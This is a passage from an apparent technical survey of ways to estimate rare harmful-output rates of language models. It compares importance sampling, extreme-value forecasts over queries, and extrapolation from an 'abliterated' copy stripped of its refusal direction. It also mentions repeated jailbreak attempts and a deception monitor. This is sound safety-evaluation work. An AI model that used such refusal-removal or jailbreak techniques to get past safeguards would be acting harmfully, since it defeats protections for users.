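Importance sampling doesn't correct a grader's errors, and it can make them harder to notice. Suppose half the proposal's responses are true failures, in the same proportions as under p, and the other half are ordinary responses from p. The weights are then about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a failure and 2 for a harmless response. With 1,000 samples and the same grader, about 95% of runs contain no false positives and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶. In the other 5%, a single false positive raises the estimate to 0.002, which is 2,000 times too high. Most runs are therefore close to the truth,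 but the average over all runs is the wrong figure of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

A proposal trained on the grader's verdicts would instead target p conditioned on a positive verdict, and 99% of the responses under that distribution are harmless. The better the training works, the more the proposal concentrates on harmless responses that the grader wrongly flags.

People can check the flagged responses when there are few enough of them. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of its o1 model's responses to 100,000 prompts. That is about 170 responses, which a small team can read in a day. Importance sampling also leaves a manageable number to read, and reviewers should start with the responses that have the largest weights because those affect the estimate most. Reading flagged responses removes false positives but can't reveal harmful responses that the grader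 failed to flag.

The other way to avoid the problem is to study failures that a program can recognise exactly, such as a rare token or an insecure comparison in code. This let Yang and colleagues verify probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Angell and colleagues studied responses that a grader judges to be harmful, and their references stop at 10⁻⁴.

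## Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones

GLD and QLD model a network's activations. A second kind of heuristic estimator measures how often failures occur where they are common, fits a curve to those rates, and extends it to where failures are rare. It can extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large one, or from an unsafe version of a model to the safe one.

### The riskiest query in a larger set

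Even if no query in a test produces a failure, some queries have a higher chance of producing one than others. Let P_x be the probability that a response to query x shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure P_x for m queries and use the results to forecast the highest P_x among a much larger number of queries, n.

A straight line fitted to probabilities would eventually pass 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score with no upper limit:

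ψ = −ln(−ln P_x).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The forecast assumes that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = b − aψ,

where a and b are constants. Raising the score by a fixed amount then always makes such queries rarer by the same factor.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Under one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the largest value exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ and β set the location and scale. For large x, this probability is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. The log probability that a single query's score exceeds x is then also approximately linear for large x.

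The theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a given model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power of the computing spent. They reason that picking the riskiest of n queries is also a form of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Even a tail of the Gumbel type can be far from straight at realistic sample sizes. If scores followed a normal distribution, one query in 100 would score at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 at least 3.09. Extending a line through those two points gives 5.38 for one query in a million, but the correct figure is 4.75.

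To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The arithmetic is easier to follow with two points. Suppose one query in 100 has a P_x of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a P_x of at least 10⁻⁴. The score rises by 0.41 between them, and the line adds another 0.41 for every further factor of ten:

| One query in | Score ψ | P_x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
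| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each step multiplies the exponent of P_x by two thirds, from −6 to −4 to −2.67 and so on. Small changes in the measurements noticeably change the forecasts. The last forecast would be 1.3% if the second measurement were 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 20% if it were 10⁻³·⁵.

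### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries that might elicit harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. P_x was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and computing it takes a single model run. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest P_x among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

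The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for forecasts from a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Their average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the overall average to 1.7. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

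Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once, as it would in deployment. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the normal curve.

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one sentence is only a stand-in for the risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. Extrapolation had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest value in the test set. This task was easier because the highest probabilities were already large enough to measure with a few hundred responses.

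None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the larger set. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would require extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

### Kinds of query that the sample lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results in an independent test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set.

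They trace the error to sampling noise, curvature in the tail, and kinds of query missing from the test set. When the line is fitted to ten scores, sampling noise tends to push forecasts up. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The fitted line therefore rises too quickly, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which tend to be too high.

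A test set that lacks some kinds of query has the opposite effect. In the worked example, suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. In that case, the line would put the highest P_x among 100,000 queries at about 1.7%, although about ten of them would have a P_x of 50%. This may be why the two tests disagree. Jones and colleagues generated the queries on each topic from one set of instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than prompts from real users.

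Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this problem if common queries carry little information about the rare ones. They instead fine-tune the model to make its risks easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, the fine-tuning reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little, but the error remained substantial.

A good fit to the test data is weak evidence that the tail has the right shape. Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of responses in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* and estimated a tail index, which is 0 for a straight-line tail and higher for a heavier one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller samples all passed a standard test of fit. Each estimate used the 100 highest values, ten times as many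 as Jones and colleagues use.

Sometimes the statistical model used to extrapolate clearly doesn't fit the data. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates over repeated attempts to jailbreak a language model, assuming that the success probabilities of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a variant of this beta model on another attack, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others never succeeded in 100. The variant failed to match even the measured results, so the paper makes no forecast beyond 100 attempts. A hundred attempts are also too few to show whether the other requests never succeed or only rarely do.

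### A line between two models

For a single prompt, a tester can vary the model. Pernice and Aranguri do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. They use Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which has lost the internal direction that leads the model to refuse requests. At each token, they mix the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · abliterated.

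At α = 0 this is the abliterated copy, and at α = 1 it is the original. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, has four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses each time, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Move back towards 1, sampling between 13 and 100 responses at each α, until none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%.
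4. Extend the line to α = 1.

A choice between two tokens should give a straight line, because equal steps in α multiply the odds of the harmful token by the same factor, and a small probability is almost equal to its odds. The curve has to level off as the probability approaches 1, which is the reason for the 50% limit. But a response contains many tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues note that straight lines for individual tokens don't generally add up to a straight line for whole responses. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the relation is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

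They tested the method on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They kept only the prompts where the original model never complied in 100 responses, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 responses. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a random prompt where the model complied than to a random prompt where it never did. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the score of naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

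This score depends only on how a method ranks the prompts. Estimates that were all a thousand times too high would get the same score, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The grouping also depends on the judge model, since one false alarm in 100,000 responses is enough to put a safe prompt in the first group.

### How a slight bend changes the estimate

Suppose a tester measures compliance rates of 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives a rate of 10⁻⁴ at α = 1. The table compares this line with three gently curved ones (parabolas on the logarithmic scale) through the same two points.

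| Shape of the curve | Rate at α = 0.4 | Rate at α = 0.5 | Rate at α = 0.6 | Rate at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Slight downward bend | 10% | 3.5% | 1% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Twice that bend | 10% | 4.0% | 1% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Slight upward bend | 10% | 2.8% | 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |

The slight bends change the rate at α = 0.5 by about 12% and the final estimate by a factor of 16. Doubling the downward bend makes the straight-line estimate 250 times too high. With 100 responses at α = 0.5, the tester would expect between three and four failures under any of these curves. Distinguishing a rate of 3.5% from one of 3.2% with reasonable confidence would take about 8,000 responses, even if the other two rates were known exactly. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, naive sampling would find its first failure after about 10,000 responses.

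Reichherzer and colleagues give a general bound on the error of extrapolating along a line that starts at a measured rate and follows the estimated slope there. The error in the logarithm of the estimate is at most the error in the measured rate, plus Δ times the error in the slope, plus CΔ²/2, where Δ is the distance to the original model and C is the greatest curvature along the path. Sampling more responses at the starting point reduces the first two terms but not the third, because those responses give an estimate of the curvature only at that point, while C depends on the whole path.

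### What each method needs and how it fails

The table compares the two kinds of extrapolation with importance sampling for a fixed prompt.

| | Forecast over queries | Line between models | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | P_x for a sample of queries | Logits of the original and a less safe version | Token probabilities of the original and a proposal |
| Assumption | Straight tail, with no risky kind of query missing | Straight line from the measured rates to the original | Proposal covers the important ways of failing |
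| Effect of more samples | More queries help, but more responses per query reduce only noise | Less noise, and measurements closer to the original | Error shrinks to zero, possibly very slowly |
| Typical wrong answer | A plausible figure, too high or too low | A plausible figure, too high or too low | Zero or far too low, and occasionally far too high |

The forecast over queries needs the least access to the model. A tester with the budget for repeated sampling can estimate P_x from responses alone, whereas the other two methods need logits or token probabilities. The forecast also doesn't require deliberately provoking failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to importance sampling for this reason, since causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Extrapolating along a line between models lacks this advantage because it relies on measurements of versions that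 fail often.

With more compute, Logit Path Extrapolation can measure lower failure rates and so extrapolate from a point closer to the original model. This reduces the error from curvature, but the compute required approaches that of naive sampling as the remaining distance shrinks. Importance sampling can converge without measuring any intermediate models.

An importance sampling estimate also gives a lower bound on P through Markov's inequality, whereas an extrapolated estimate gives neither an upper nor a lower bound unless the tester can bound the curvature.

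### Comparisons on the same prompts

Pernice and Aranguri compared Logit Path Extrapolation with importance sampling on the same HarmBench prompts, and extrapolation ranked the prompts better. However, they used the abliterated model itself as the proposal for the whole response, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues apply to limit the variability of the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal.

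Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two estimators more closely by applying both to the same 1,024 responses in each case. They also tested importance sampling with a proposal chosen specifically for that method, which required three to four times as many labelled responses. In the table, typical error is the median factor by which estimates differed from direct measurements, and spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to measurement varied.

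| Method | Typical error, short expressions | Spread | Typical error, function bodies | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Importance sampling, same responses | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Importance sampling, chosen proposal | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

The methods have similar typical errors and differ mainly in their worst cases. In one coding task, 309 of the 1,024 responses failed, but none of the failing programs matched those that the original model writes when it fails. The importance sampling estimate from these responses was 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was only 1.3 times too high.

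Some of that accuracy was probably luck. Reichherzer and colleagues used the same line to estimate the failure rate at an earlier stage of the model's fine-tuning, closer to the measured point, and that estimate was five times too high. If the true curve were straight, an error in the line's slope would make the more distant estimate less accurate. It was more accurate, so the true curve probably bends back towards the line.

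Extrapolation did worst when it started from a model that failed too often. In one case, 698 of 1,024 responses failed, and extrapolation overestimated two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. Both versions of importance sampling were within 6%. Reichherzer and colleagues now reject any starting point with a failure rate above 50%, but they added this rule after seeing the result.

When they also deliberately moved the starting point one step further from the original model, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurements. All 35 importance sampling estimates were still within that range after two steps. After three, their typical error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low because the new sample lacked a single response that had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the previous step.

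These comparisons all concern lines between models. None of them tests the forecast over queries against importance sampling. The forecast predicts the risk of queries that nobody has tested, while importance sampling measures the risk of a given query. Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to measure each P_x, and Angell and colleagues later fed such estimates into extreme-value forecasts for unseen queries. Errors in the estimates then carry over to the forecast. If importance sampling returns zero for one of the riskiest queries, that query drops out of the highest scores, and the line is fitted to the safer ones that remain.
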